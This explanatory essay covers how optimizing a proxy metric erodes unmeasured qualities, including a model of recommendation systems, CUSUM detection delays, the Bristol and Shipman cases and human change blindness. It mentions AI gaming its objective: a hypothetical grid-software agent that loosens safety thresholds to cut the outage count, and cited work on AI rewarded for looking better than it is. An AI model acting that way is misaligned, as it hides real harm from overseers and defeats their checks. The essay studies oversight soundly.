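# Noticing the Decline of Unmeasured Qualities in Optimized Systems

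## Why the correction of incomplete objectives depends on someone noticing

People use numbers to manage large systems. Hospitals report waiting times, schools report exam results, video sites count minutes watched, and AI developers publish benchmark scores. A system's *headline metric* is the figure that people judge it by and optimize it for. No headline metric covers everything people want from a system. Waiting times, for example, don't measure how carefully doctors listen. An *unmeasured quality* is something people value in a system's results that no regular measurement records. Optimization can reduce these qualities because staff hours, money and attention are finite, and pursuing the headline metric tends to draw them away from areas where nobody measures the loss.

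Most optimized systems have an *overseer*, the person or body that watches the system and can change its objective or stop it. The overseer can add a declining quality to the objective, but only after someone notices the decline. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a sufficiently capable AI tends towards catastrophe if it pursues a fixed goal about outcomes, but it also notes that a designer can typically patch the goal against any particular failure after identifying it. An unmeasured quality is by definition missing from the figures that an overseer regularly reads, so somebody has to notice its decline in some other way, and soon enough for the correction to matter.

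### Four valued attributes, two of them in the objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models the problem mathematically. In the model, a human values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The human can act only through a robot (the paper's word for any AI agent) and gives it a *proxy objective*, a stated goal that covers only some of these attributes. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can increase only if another decreases.

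Their example is a system that ranks posts or videos for users. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the system's true value is the sum of these four attributes. User attention and screen space are finite, so in the model the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity take effort and money to measure, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers put revenue and engagement quality into the proxy objective and leave out diversity and well-being. The site starts with a chronological or random ranking, under which diversity and well-being are high.

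In a simplified version with round numbers, revenue and engagement quality both equal *a*, and diversity and well-being both equal *c*. If the system uses all the room it has, then *a*² + *c*² = 50. The proxy is 2*a*, and the true value is 2*a* + 2*c*.

| Each measured attribute (*a*) | Each unmeasured attribute (*c*) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
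| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The optimization raises the true value up to the second row. Revenue and engagement start so low that an extra unit of either lowers diversity or well-being by only about a seventh of a unit. At *a* = 5 the loss equals the gain, and the true value peaks at 20. By *a* = 7, each further unit of revenue or engagement lowers diversity or well-being by seven units. The decline is not visible in the proxy, which rises from 2 to 10 to 14 while the true value goes from 16 to 20 and back to 16.

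This makes life hard for an overseer in two ways. Everything that happened before the peak is honest evidence that the proxy works, so confidence in it is highest just when it stops deserving any. And the early decline is faint. The step from *a* = 5 to *a* = 6 costs half a unit of true value, and the next step costs three and a half. The loss is smallest, and hardest to see in the total, at the time when a correction would be cheapest. A decline that proceeds in many small steps like this, as opposed to a sudden drop, is *drift*. (Machine-learning engineers also use the word for any change in the data that a model receives.)

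Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, describes a real ranking system that had the same problem. Clicks rose and routine accuracy figures held steady, but session quality, retention and user trust declined as the feed filled with sensational, repetitive items. The team took several weeks to notice. Pandey doesn't name the company or the system, so outsiders can't check the account, and it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

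### What a fixed objective leads to

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the designers never revisit their choice of proxy and the robot's optimization settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above that minimum, the robot could give up a little more of it to increase an attribute the proxy includes.

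That may or may not be a disaster. In the table, where diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero, the end state is worth 14.1 to users, a modest loss from the initial 16. The stronger theorem shows that the loss is unlimited if two conditions hold. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The true value then eventually drops below any given level, whichever attributes the designers chose and however the robot pursues them.

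The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research on making AI systems pursue what people intend, lists a version of these conditions that is sufficient for the result. Each attribute brings diminishing returns, which shrink towards zero. The resources an attribute requires and the benefit it brings do not depend on the level of the others. An extra unit of any attribute always requires at least some minimum amount of resources. Most of these are ordinary economic assumptions, but how far an attribute can fall has to be argued case by case. The diversity of a feed can fall no further than one item repeated endlessly, while the well-being of a community can get much worse than indifferent.

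Choosing a better proxy would not have prevented the loss in the recommendation example either. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran the example with every possible pair of attributes, and each pair eventually produced a net loss.

### Checks at regular intervals

Apart from a robot that somehow holds every unmentioned attribute constant, the remedy they analyse is interaction. The human no longer sets the objective once and leaves, but returns at a fixed interval. Each visit has the same steps:

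1. The human sees the whole history of states, from the start to the present moment.
2. The human keeps the current proxy objective, replaces it with another, or switches the robot off.
3. The robot pursues whatever objective it now has until the next visit. If it is off, the world stays as it is.

This alone guarantees nothing. A robot could destroy a vast amount of diversity for very little revenue within the first interval, so a human who wants to guard against every possible robot has to switch it off immediately and gain nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an "efficient" robot, one that reduces unmentioned attributes only as far as doing so improves the proxy.

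With such a robot, the human can increase true value by choosing the proxy afresh at each visit, using the attributes where a unit of resources currently adds most to true value. Near the current state, any rise in the proxy is then also a rise in true value. Before the robot leaves that neighbourhood, the human chooses again or stops it. In the worked example, a unit of resources initially adds seven times as much true value in revenue or engagement as in diversity or well-being, so the designers' original proxy is exactly right at the start. At *a* = 5, a unit adds the same amount in all four and true value can rise no further, so the human should signal the robot to switch off.

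The guarantee also requires that the robot's fastest possible rate of change, multiplied by the time between visits, be too small to move the world out of the safe neighbourhood. Suppose *a* rises by one unit a month. A human who visits monthly finds the four attributes level in month four and stops the robot at a true value of 20. One who visits every six months sees the first row of the table and then the fourth. The proxy has grown sevenfold between those visits, and the true value is 16 at both. Anyone who compares only the two totals will conclude that the system did no harm, although the true value rose by a quarter and fell back in between, and diversity and well-being each fell from 7 to 1. A reviewer in the Alignment Newsletter found it interesting that the frequency of visits matters even in a world where every change can be undone. The robot must also leave the human free to change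 the objective, a requirement the paper states but does not derive.

The strongest assumption, that the human observes the full state, is in the first step. A "state" in this model is the list of all attribute values, including those the proxy omits. The human therefore knows community well-being as exactly as advertising revenue, has every past value for comparison, and knows how much each attribute currently matters. The proof does not cover a human who sees only some of this, or sees it late.

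The protocol assumes that people can perfectly observe the attributes the objective leaves out, which is reasonable in some settings. The paper's general explanation for incomplete objectives is that writing everything down takes too much engineering and thought, and people often recognize what they cannot specify. A customer, for example, knows a rude reply on sight without being able to define rudeness in code. In the recommendation example, however, the missing attribute is well-being, which is extremely hard to measure. If the designers could not measure it when they wrote the objective, a scheduled check will not make it visible.

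Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave limits on human rationality to future work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that people see everything when they rate an AI system's behavior, and proves conditions under which training on those ratings rewards the system for looking better than it is. More generally, Marklund and colleagues call continual updating of the objective a promising remedy but leave open when it would avert a catastrophe.

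### Four stages of noticing

According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), a person can oversee a system effectively if four conditions hold: an action that averts the risk is available, the person is in a position to take it, the person knows that the risk is imminent and which action would help, and the person wants to help. These conditions don't require perfect knowledge, but the third still requires a lot when the risk is a slow decline in something that nobody measures. The process from decline to correction has four stages, and it can fail at any of them.

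Someone can notice a decline only if it changes something that a person could in principle observe, and it may not. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) concerns automated risk decisions, such as those in consumer credit, where the true outcome arrives long after the decision and monitors rely on indirect signs. When the incoming cases changed, the monitors caught the problem every time, with one reading more than fifty times its alarm threshold. When the cases looked the same as before but their relation to the outcome had changed, the monitors never caught it, because every reading was identical to the healthy one. A more sensitive alarm would not have helped, since the monitored data contained no sign of the change.

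Correcting an incomplete objective depends on someone paying attention to the signs of trouble. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that manages the software of an electricity grid and whose reward depends partly on the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. Anyone who opened the file could see the new values, but to an overseer who follows the outage count, the grid appears to be getting more reliable. Pandey's ranking system also produced signs of trouble, but they were long-term signals that belonged to other teams and were rarely sampled. Overseers also have to sustain their attention over time, so *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) includes the ability to retain attention among the requirements of effective oversight.

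**The comparison uses the right baseline.** A *baseline* is the past state against which people judge the present one. The true value of 16 in the fourth row of the table equals the starting value but is a fifth below the peak. The right comparison depends on what the overseer wants to know, and neither comparison is possible if the record begins after the peak. There is also a case for comparing the present with what would have happened without the AI, since people would have gone on improving things. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, call a result harmful when it falls below what would have happened if nobody had deployed the AI. In their toy grid world, the value without the AI is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the favourable state at the outset and 3.7 from improvements still to come. A system that kept everything exactly as it found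 it would look harmless compared with the past, but it would deprive people of nearly half the value they could expect without it.

Correction requires someone to believe a reading that shows decline and to act on it. An overseer may mistake a correct reading for noise, lack the authority to intervene, or have reasons to prefer the headline metric. Knowing that something has declined also does not determine what to do. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* treats this as a separate gap. Its monitors can establish that the evidence behind a decision has weakened, but the right response depends on the consequences of mistakes, the regulator's requirements and whether a fallback exists.

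The *detection latency* is the time from the start of a decline to the moment an overseer recognizes it. The first three stages all add to it. In the worked example, the decline starts in month four. An overseer who visits every six months and compares the new state with the peak recognizes the decline in month six, after a loss of four units. One who compares the new state with the starting total does not recognize it on that visit. A *miss* is a real decline that goes unreported, and a *false alarm* is a report of a decline that did not happen. If a decline leaves some trace in what the overseer watches, reacting to weaker signs can reduce misses, but it usually causes more false alarms, and each false alarm may lead the overseer to remove an objective that was doing good. In the recommendation example, an overseer who switched the system off at *a* = 2, after the first dip in diversity,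 would have given up more than half of the gain.

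## How long a decline stays hidden in the data

Some of the delay in detecting a decline comes from people getting tired, changing jobs and looking at other things. The rest comes from noise in the data, and diligence can't remove it. To see how long the delay from noise alone is, imagine replacing the overseer's judgement with a statistical rule that uses every observation and never skips a day. Its designer knows the exact baseline and how large a drop to look for, so the rule works under better conditions than any real overseer does.

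### The CUSUM chart

The standard rule of this kind is the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. One poor reading is weak evidence of a decline, because single readings vary by chance. A CUSUM adds up the shortfalls and signals a decline when the total is unlikely to be due to chance.

It has two settings, an allowance and a threshold. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives half a standard deviation as a common allowance and four standard deviations as a common threshold. (The standard deviation measures how widely single readings scatter around their average.) To watch for a decline:

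1. Measure how far the new reading lies below the baseline. A reading above the baseline counts as negative.
2. Subtract the allowance, so that an ordinary reading lowers the total.
3. Add the result to the running total. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise the alarm if the total exceeds the threshold.

Here is an invented series, in standard deviations, with an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 4:

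| Observation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance below baseline | 0.2 | −0.6 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.2 |

The alarm comes at the eighth observation. No reading is even two standard deviations below the baseline, so someone judging them one at a time could reasonably have ignored all eight.

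The reset in step 3 prevents a system from building up credit during a run of good results. *Debate*, a comparison of methods for monitoring surgeons, points out that the chart can then quickly reveal a deterioration that follows such a run. The textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* recommends setting the allowance to half the size of the drop that people want to detect quickly, which requires choosing that size in advance.

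### Delay and false alarms

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays real ones, and it can't eliminate false alarms altogether. Chronopoulou and Fellouris (2011), in *Optimal sequential change-detection for fractional diffusion-type processes*, prove for a broad class of processes that a CUSUM left running will eventually raise an alarm even if nothing changes. Designers therefore limit how often false alarms happen.

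Could a cleverer rule do better? For independent readings and a sudden change of known size, it could not. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, recount the two results that settled this. The statistician Gary Lorden showed that the CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay when false alarms are very rare, and George Moustakides later proved that it is exactly optimal at any given rate of false alarms. The delay is approximately

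delay ≈ ln γ / D

where γ is the average number of observations between false alarms. *D* is the average evidence of a change that each observation after the change supplies (formally, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions). *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula as a budget: the rule must collect ln γ units of evidence before it may stop, and it gets *D* units at a time.

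The logarithm comes from the threshold. According to *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019), a threshold of *h* units of evidence guarantees an average of at least e^*h* observations between false alarms, while the delay grows only in proportion to *h*. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds a fixed amount to the delay, and that amount is small if each observation is informative. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* tries to detect when a language model starts making things up, and estimates that the signals it uses supply about 3.5 units of evidence per token (a word or piece of a word). At the paper's false-alarm setting, the theoretical minimum delay is between one and two tokens.

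Slight declines in quality take much longer to detect. If readings follow a normal distribution and their average drops by *d* standard deviations, *D* equals *d*²/2, so a drop one tenth as large provides one hundredth of the evidence per observation. With one false alarm per 1,000 observations, ln γ is 6.9, and the formula gives a delay of about 14 observations for *d* = 1 and about 1,400 for *d* = 0.1.

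The figure of 1,400 can't be right. A chart that goes off every 1,000 observations when nothing is wrong will not take longer than that during a real decline. The formula is accurate only when false alarms are very rare, and for small drops one in 1,000 is not rare enough. Chronopoulou and Fellouris derive exact expressions for a process that the chart follows continuously, which are also a good approximation for separate readings. If *c* is the threshold, then

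γ × D = e^*c* − *c* − 1  and  delay × D = e^−*c* + *c* − 1.

For *d* = 0.1, *D* is 0.005 and γ × *D* is 5, which requires a threshold of about 2.09. The delay multiplied by *D* is then 1.21, and the delay is 243 observations.

| Drop (standard deviations) | Simple formula, one false alarm per 1,000 | Exact, one per 1,000 | Exact, one per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 10 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 31 | 49 |
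| 0.3 | 154 | 65 | 114 |
| 0.1 | 1,382 | 243 | 605 |

An organization that gets one reading a month would need about 20 years to collect 243 readings. One that gets thousands a day could have them within hours, but only if the readings are independent. A thousand ratings from one afternoon share that afternoon's circumstances, so they may give no more information than a much smaller number of independent ratings.

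The figure of 243 observations also makes the chart look better than it is. When nothing is wrong, the chart still raises an alarm every 1,000 observations on average, so a real decline of this size only cuts the average wait to about a quarter. If real declines are rare, most alarms will be false, and an overseer who has investigated several false alarms has good reason to doubt the next one.

### Correlates and diluted losses

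These figures apply only if somebody records the quality itself. If nobody does, an overseer has to rely on a correlate, such as the number of complaints. Suppose the correlation between the two is 0.3 (0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one), and that a decline in quality affects the correlate as ordinary variation in quality does. A drop of one standard deviation in quality then appears as a shift of 0.3 standard deviations in the correlate. Each observation provides 9% as much evidence as a direct measurement would, and if false alarms are very rare, the delay is about eleven times as long.

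At more ordinary settings the increase is smaller. With one false alarm per 1,000 observations, the exact delay rises from 10 to 65 observations, about sixfold. With one per million, it rises from 24 to 216, about ninefold. For a drop of 0.1 and one false alarm per 1,000 observations, the delay rises only from 243 to 578, but an alarm that late is hard to distinguish from a false one.

Losses are also hard to see when they fall on a small share of cases. If a tenth of users get worse service, the average over all users drops by a tenth of what those users lose. An overseer who watches that average and keeps false alarms very rare will take a hundred times as long to detect the loss as if it had fallen on every user, because the delay grows with the inverse square of the share. At 0.8%, the share initially affected by a routing fault at the AI developer Anthropic, detection takes over 15,000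 times as long.

An overseer who already suspects the right group can avoid most of this delay. Watching only the affected tenth of users makes the delay ten times as long instead of a hundred, because one observation in ten comes from that group and each shows the full loss.

The same arithmetic applies to a single comparison between an old and a new version of a system. Suppose an AI model solves 70% of tasks and its successor solves 67%. A tester runs each version on its own random sample, wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists. The standard formula for the number of tasks per version is

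*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) / 0.03² ≈ 3,800.

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk, the 0.84 to the 80% chance, and the middle bracket to the random variation in the two results. With 500 tasks per version, the tester would detect the drop only about 17% of the time. Running both versions on the same tasks usually reduces the number needed, because neither version then gets an easier mix.

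### Slow drift

When a quality drifts downward instead of dropping suddenly, each observation provides almost no evidence at first, then more as the decline continues. Liang and colleagues extend the theory to changes that develop over time. Under some technical conditions, the shortest achievable delay is roughly the time the accumulated evidence takes to reach ln γ. Their worked example is exponential growth, which they use to monitor pandemics, but the theorem also covers a steady linear decline.

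Suppose quality falls by *b* standard deviations with each observation. After *n* observations it is down by *bn*, and the latest observation supplies *b*²*n*²/2 units of evidence. The sum of the evidence so far is about *b*²*n*³/6. Setting this equal to ln γ gives

delay ≈ (6 ln γ / *b*²)^(1/3).

With one false alarm per 1,000 observations:

| Drift per observation | Delay | Depth of the decline at the alarm | Loss summed over all observations |
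|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 75 observations | 0.75 | 28 |
| 0.001 | 346 observations | 0.35 | 60 |

The chart detects the slower drift later, but by then quality has fallen less than half as far. That helps an overseer who mainly fears a collapse, since a slow decline can be found while it is still small. But if every day of reduced quality harms someone, the slower drift is worse, because the total loss before detection roughly doubles. These estimates probably overstate the delays somewhat, as does the simple formula for sudden drops.

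The calculation assumes that the designer knows the form and speed of the drift. According to Liang and colleagues, if only the speed is unknown, a version of the chart that tries a range of speeds and keeps the best fit can achieve the same delay in the limit of rare false alarms. The assumed form still has to be correct, and the baseline has to stay fixed, because a baseline that follows recent readings falls along with the quality.

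Detecting drift also requires keeping old readings. A chart for sudden drops can discard each reading after updating the total, but with drift, a new reading can make an earlier starting date fit best. In a three-reading example from Liang and colleagues, the third reading moves the best estimate of the start from the second reading back to the first. To save computation, the paper limits how far back the chart looks, but its guarantee requires this window to be longer than the detection delay. A team that keeps 100 readings therefore has no such guarantee for a drift that takes 346 readings to detect.

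Some changes fade over time. If the evidence per observation falls in inverse proportion to the time since the change, the total builds up so slowly that detection becomes extremely poor. A decline that mostly repairs itself can therefore cause lasting harm without the chart detecting it.

### Bristol and Shipman

Two British medical scandals show how such charts might have performed on real records. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, too many babies died after heart surgery in the 1980s and early 1990s. Harold Shipman, a general practitioner near Manchester, murdered patients for over two decades. In both cases the signs built up in records that nobody was monitoring in this way, although neither is a case of optimization eroding a quality.

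A chart of deaths has to allow for how ill the patients were. *Debate* describes a CUSUM that does this by scoring each patient by expected risk and outcome. If the chart is set to detect a doubling of the odds of death, the death of a patient with a 10% expected risk adds 0.60 to the total and that patient's survival subtracts 0.10, so it takes about six such survivals to offset one death. For a patient with a 50% risk, a death adds only 0.29 and a survival subtracts 0.41.

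In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) applied a close relative of this chart to both cases. For Bristol, they used operations on children under one year old between 1984 and 1995, and found that the alarm could have come after the 1991 national register of heart surgery was published. The hospital called in outside reviewers in early 1995. The Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry lists six principal sources of data that existed at the time, including the surgeons' own logs, but a chart also needs an expected death rate, which the national register could supply. Spiegelhalter (1999) compared Bristol with other specialist centres for the inquiry, more than four years after the last operations in the data.

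Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that the same method could have raised an alarm about the doctor Harold Shipman in 1985 or not until 1997, the year before his arrest, depending on the data source and the death rate they compared him with.

Spiegelhalter and Best (2004) say in *Shipman's statistical legacy* that Shipman was theoretically detectable at the end of 1985. In January 1986 he killed an 81-year-old woman, the 65th of the 215 confirmed and 45 probable victims identified by the public inquiry. More than two thirds of his victims died after the chart could have signalled, but even on the most favourable assumptions, about 60 had died before then.

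In practice nobody could have drawn the chart, because data on death rates among individual GPs' patients were never available. When researchers at Imperial College London later tried to assemble them for the inquiry, they found usable records only from 1993 onward. Death rates varied more than thirtyfold between GPs, even after adjusting for patients' ages. Of the 1,009 GPs in the study, 12 crossed the alarm threshold between 1993 and 1999. One was Shipman, and the other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their figures.

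England and Wales had about 27,000 GPs, so at the same rate nearly 300 innocent doctors would have come under suspicion over those seven years. An alarm threshold designed for one chart is too low for thousands of charts. If each of 27,000 charts gives one false alarm per 1,000 months, an inspector gets 27 false alarms every month.

Spiegelhalter and Best also mention proposals to register patients with a practice instead of an individual GP. In a practice of seven doctors, one murderer's victims would be counted together with deaths among six colleagues' patients. By the inverse-square rule, the chart would need up to 49 times as many observations. Records would come in seven times as fast, so the wait in years would be up to seven times as long.

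Charts of this kind work better where hospitals already collect the outcome and the expected risk for every patient. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* applied the method of Spiegelhalter and colleagues retrospectively to 23,020 heart bypass operations in Massachusetts. The method raised six alerts across 83 yearly records of individual hospitals, compared with five in the state's public reports. Mortality alerts also went off at Mid Staffordshire, an English hospital trust, while patients there received very poor care. Spiegelhalter and Best recommend using alarms as a screening tool, followed by a cautious investigation in several stages into the cause of each one.

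## Why people fail to see slow change

When nobody measures a quality, people have to notice its decline by comparing what they see, hear or taste with their memory of how it used to be. Psychologists have tested how much slow change people miss in pictures, food and graphs.

### Steps too small to notice

The *just noticeable difference* is the smallest difference between two things that a person can reliably detect, where "reliably" means on some agreed share of trials, such as three in four. The nineteenth-century German physician Ernst Heinrich Weber found that it grows with the starting level. Weber's law is

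Δ*I* / *I* = *k*

where *I* is the starting level, Δ*I* is the just noticeable difference and *k* is roughly constant for a given kind of sensation. Someone who can just tell 100 grams from 102 needs about 20 extra grams to notice a difference from a kilogram.

Suppose *k* is 10% for waiting times, and a clinic's 20-minute wait gets 5% longer every month. Each monthly increase is half the just noticeable difference, but after 15 months the wait is nearly 42 minutes. The first increase adds one minute and the last adds about two, so a longer wait can grow by more minutes in a month without being noticed.

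*Levels of Salt Reduction in Bread, Acceptability and Purchase Intention*, a tasting study in Mozambique, reported results that roughly fit the law. Tasters did not notice a 56% cut in sodium, a drop of about 157 milligrams from about 280 milligrams per 100 grams of bread, but they did notice the smaller difference between 105 milligrams and none.

Small steps can't be the whole explanation, though. The threshold is probabilistic, so people sometimes notice a step below it. If patients had an independent 5% chance of noticing each monthly step in the clinic, a patient who came every month would have about a 54% chance of noticing at least one of the 15. More importantly, a patient who compared the last month with the first would face a difference about eleven times the threshold. To miss that difference, people must either compare the present only with the recent past or compare it badly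 with the distant past.

### Watching a change and missing it

People can also miss changes well above the threshold, a failure psychologists call *change blindness*. A sudden change normally produces a flicker that draws attention, and early experiments hid the flicker behind a blink or a blank screen. Rensink's review *Change Detection* (2002) concludes that people need focused attention to detect a change. If so, people might miss a change slow enough to produce no flicker, even without a blink or a blank screen to hide it.

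Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, tested whether people notice gradual changes in photographs. In one experiment an object appeared or disappeared, and in the other an object or region changed colour. One group watched each picture dissolve into its altered version over 12 seconds, in 144 small steps. A second group saw the original for just over 11 seconds, then a blank screen for a quarter of a second, then the altered picture. Everyone knew to look for a change. At the end they clicked where they thought it was, and a click within about a centimetre counted as a detection. Another group saw only one picture of each pair and guessed what might change, and a control group saw the two versions switch instantly.

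| Type of change | Instant switch | 12-second dissolve | Across a blank screen | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object appears or disappears | 97% | 64% | 57% | 16% |
| Object or region changes colour | 92% | 31% | 41% | 20% |

The gap between 64% and 57% could easily be chance. Objects that fade in or out also look transparent halfway through, which may have made some of them easier to notice. Colour changes don't have this problem, and observers found fewer of them in the dissolve than across the blank. That difference only just reached statistical significance, with 12 people in each group. The evidence is stronger that observers found fewer changes in both of these conditions than with the instant switch. If observers who missed a change guessed as well as the guessing group, then observers actually saw only about 14% of the gradual colour changes.

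Simons and colleagues report that observers could see these changes happening if they were already attending to the right part of the picture, so the changes were not too faint to see. Bigger changes in area, contrast or colour were not reliably easier to find.

People can miss gradual change even in something that matters to them, such as a face. In *Change blindness to gradual changes in facial expressions*, David, Laloyaux and colleagues (2006) showed students scenes with three actors, one of whom changed from a neutral to an emotional expression over 12 seconds. Only 15% of observers noticed, although they were looking for a gradual change. They identified sudden changes 84% of the time. When a blank screen separated the two expressions, detection was about three times as high as in the gradual condition. Faces did help somewhat, since observers noticed changes of expression more often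 than colour changes in the same scenes.

Simons and colleagues suggest that the blank screen may help because it makes people change their strategy. People who expect a break know that the original picture will vanish and try to memorize it, while people watching a continuous scene may memorize little because they trust that they will notice any visible change. The researchers call this speculative. They mention one person in a pilot study of gradual colour changes who realized that the changes were not drawing her attention. She began to study the picture at the start, close her eyes, and open them at the end, trying to remember the colours. The paper doesn't give her score, so it is unclear how well this worked.

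### Why memory doesn't reveal the difference

An observer who misses a slow change as it happens could still notice that the final picture differs from the first. Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024), in *Memory representations during slow change blindness*, investigated why people rarely do. They showed people a 20-second cartoon in which a large central area, such as a floor or a car, changed colour over 16 seconds. In their second experiment, 96.6% of 417 people did not report the change.

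The researchers then tested what these people remembered. As soon as the video ended, some participants saw plain grey, which leaves very short-lived visual memory intact, while others saw a busy cartoon, which wipes it out. Participants then saw a test picture and judged whether the area had the same colour as at the end of the video.

After the grey screen, people accepted the final colour as "the same" more often than the initial colour, so they remembered the recent past fairly precisely. After the busy cartoon, they accepted the initial and final colours about equally often, and a colour halfway between them at least as often. They usually rejected a very different colour, so they were not purely guessing. In a further experiment, the colour never changed. After the cartoon, people accepted a similar colour they had never seen about as often as the actual one.

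People therefore seem to have two memories to compare with the present. The precise one disappears as soon as something new replaces it, and the lasting one is too coarse to separate yellow from orange. Frey and colleagues conclude that people might not see the change even if they made a comparison.

If this account is right, people should notice a slow change once it is big enough for their coarse memory to register. The companion paper, *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli* (Frey, Koenig and colleagues, 2024), only partly supports this prediction. Almost nobody noticed a slow change from yellow to orange, and about a quarter of viewers noticed the larger change from blue to yellow. The other three quarters missed a change that even a coarse memory should have registered. Some of them probably never compared the current color with the earlier one.

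Most of the videos in the companion paper also contained quick changes, such as a rocket tilting, which might have distracted viewers from the slow one. When Frey and colleagues removed the quick changes, viewers still missed 97.7% of the slow ones. Asking viewers after every video whether anything had changed did not make them better at noticing changes in later videos.

In *Sustained change blindness to incremental scene rotation*, Hollingworth and Henderson (2004) found that people can miss a slow change and still notice its reversal. They rotated a scene one degree at a time, and observers often came to regard a clearly different viewpoint as the original one. When the scene jumped back to its starting position, people who had missed the rotation reliably noticed the jump. These people had updated their memory of the scene without realizing that it had changed.

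This suggests a promising test for an overseer, which is to switch a system briefly back to an old version so that months of drift show up in one visible step. But the same experiment also suggests that people who have adjusted to the current version may think the old one is what has gone wrong.

### Bread with less and less salt

Experiments on food last for weeks, and participants judge what they eat. Health authorities want people to eat less salt, and manufacturers often prefer to cut it in small steps so that customers don't notice. This is a deliberate and probably beneficial use of the same mechanism that hides a decline.

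Girgis, Neal and colleagues (2003), in *A one-quarter reduction in the salt content of bread can be made without detection*, ran a randomized trial with 110 staff members at a Sydney hospital. One group ate ordinary bread for six weeks, while the other ate bread whose salt content fell by a further 5% each week. The researchers compared the share of each group that reported a difference in saltiness and concluded that the gradual reduction could be made without people noticing.

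A Dutch trial cut the salt in bread further than the Sydney trial did, but it measured how much bread people ate, not whether they noticed the change. *Bread with 50% less salt is just as appetizing* (Medical Xpress, 2011) reports that 116 people chose their breakfast from a buffet every weekday for four weeks without knowing what the study was about. Two of the three groups got bread with less salt each week, and for one of those two the bread also contained salt substitutes. *Effect of Salt Reduction on Consumer Acceptance and Sensory Quality of Food*, a review, reports that a 50% reduction did not lower the amount of bread people ate. This is weaker evidence about perception than the Sydney trial, because people may eat just as much of something after noticing that it has changed.

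Neither trial shows that the small steps hid the change, because neither had a third group that got the whole cut at once. *Effect of 25% Sodium Reduction on Sales of a Top-Selling Bread*, a trial in remote Australian community stores, mentions taste tests in which consumers could not tell bread with a quarter less salt from regular bread. The Mozambican tasters missed an even larger difference. People may be bad at tasting differences in the salt in bread, whether the salt is cut gradually or all at once.

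People notice reduced salt more easily in some breads than in others. *Is a Consumer Perception of Salt Modification a Sensory or a Behavioural Phenomenon?* found that cutting salt by 15% made people like multigrain bread less but had no significant effect on how much they liked white bread. A reduction that is safe for one product can therefore be too large for a closely related one.

The longest record comes from New Zealand, where the Heart Foundation reports in *Success: less salt in our daily bread* that the average sodium content of packaged white bread fell by 25% between 2003 and 2023, and says that people did not notice. Stable sales are consistent with that, but also with customers noticing and not minding. Because the average loaf was changing, shoppers also had fewer unchanged loaves to compare theirs with.

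### Making slow change look sudden

Climate researchers use "the boiling frog" as a name for public indifference to gradual warming, after the proverb in which a frog stays in slowly heated water until it is too late. The proverb is not evidence about how people perceive change. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues looked for a way to present gradual trends so that people take them more seriously.

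*Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025) reports an experiment in which 799 people were recruited and told about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake for skating. One group saw a graph of average winter temperatures over 80 years, and the other saw a graph showing only whether the lake had frozen each year. Each temperature graph was paired with a lake graph whose trend over time was equally strong. After exclusions, the temperature group rated the impact of climate change on the town at 6.6 out of 10 and the lake group at 7.5, a difference of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). The lake group even thought the temperature had changed more, although only the other group had seen temperatures.

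Part of the reason seems to be an illusion of sudden change. In a second experiment with 398 people, 73% of those who saw lake data thought the pattern shifted at a particular point, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures, though neither series contained a sudden shift. In both groups, people who perceived a shift also rated the impact higher.

A statistical model used to estimate the most likely year of a sudden change had a similar tendency. In temperature data, the model can treat a slow rise as ordinary scatter around an average. Yes-or-no data have no separate scatter to absorb the trend, so a run of years in which the lake did not freeze looks like a break. When Liu and colleagues set the model's temperature scatter far below its actual level, the model found breaks in the temperature data too.

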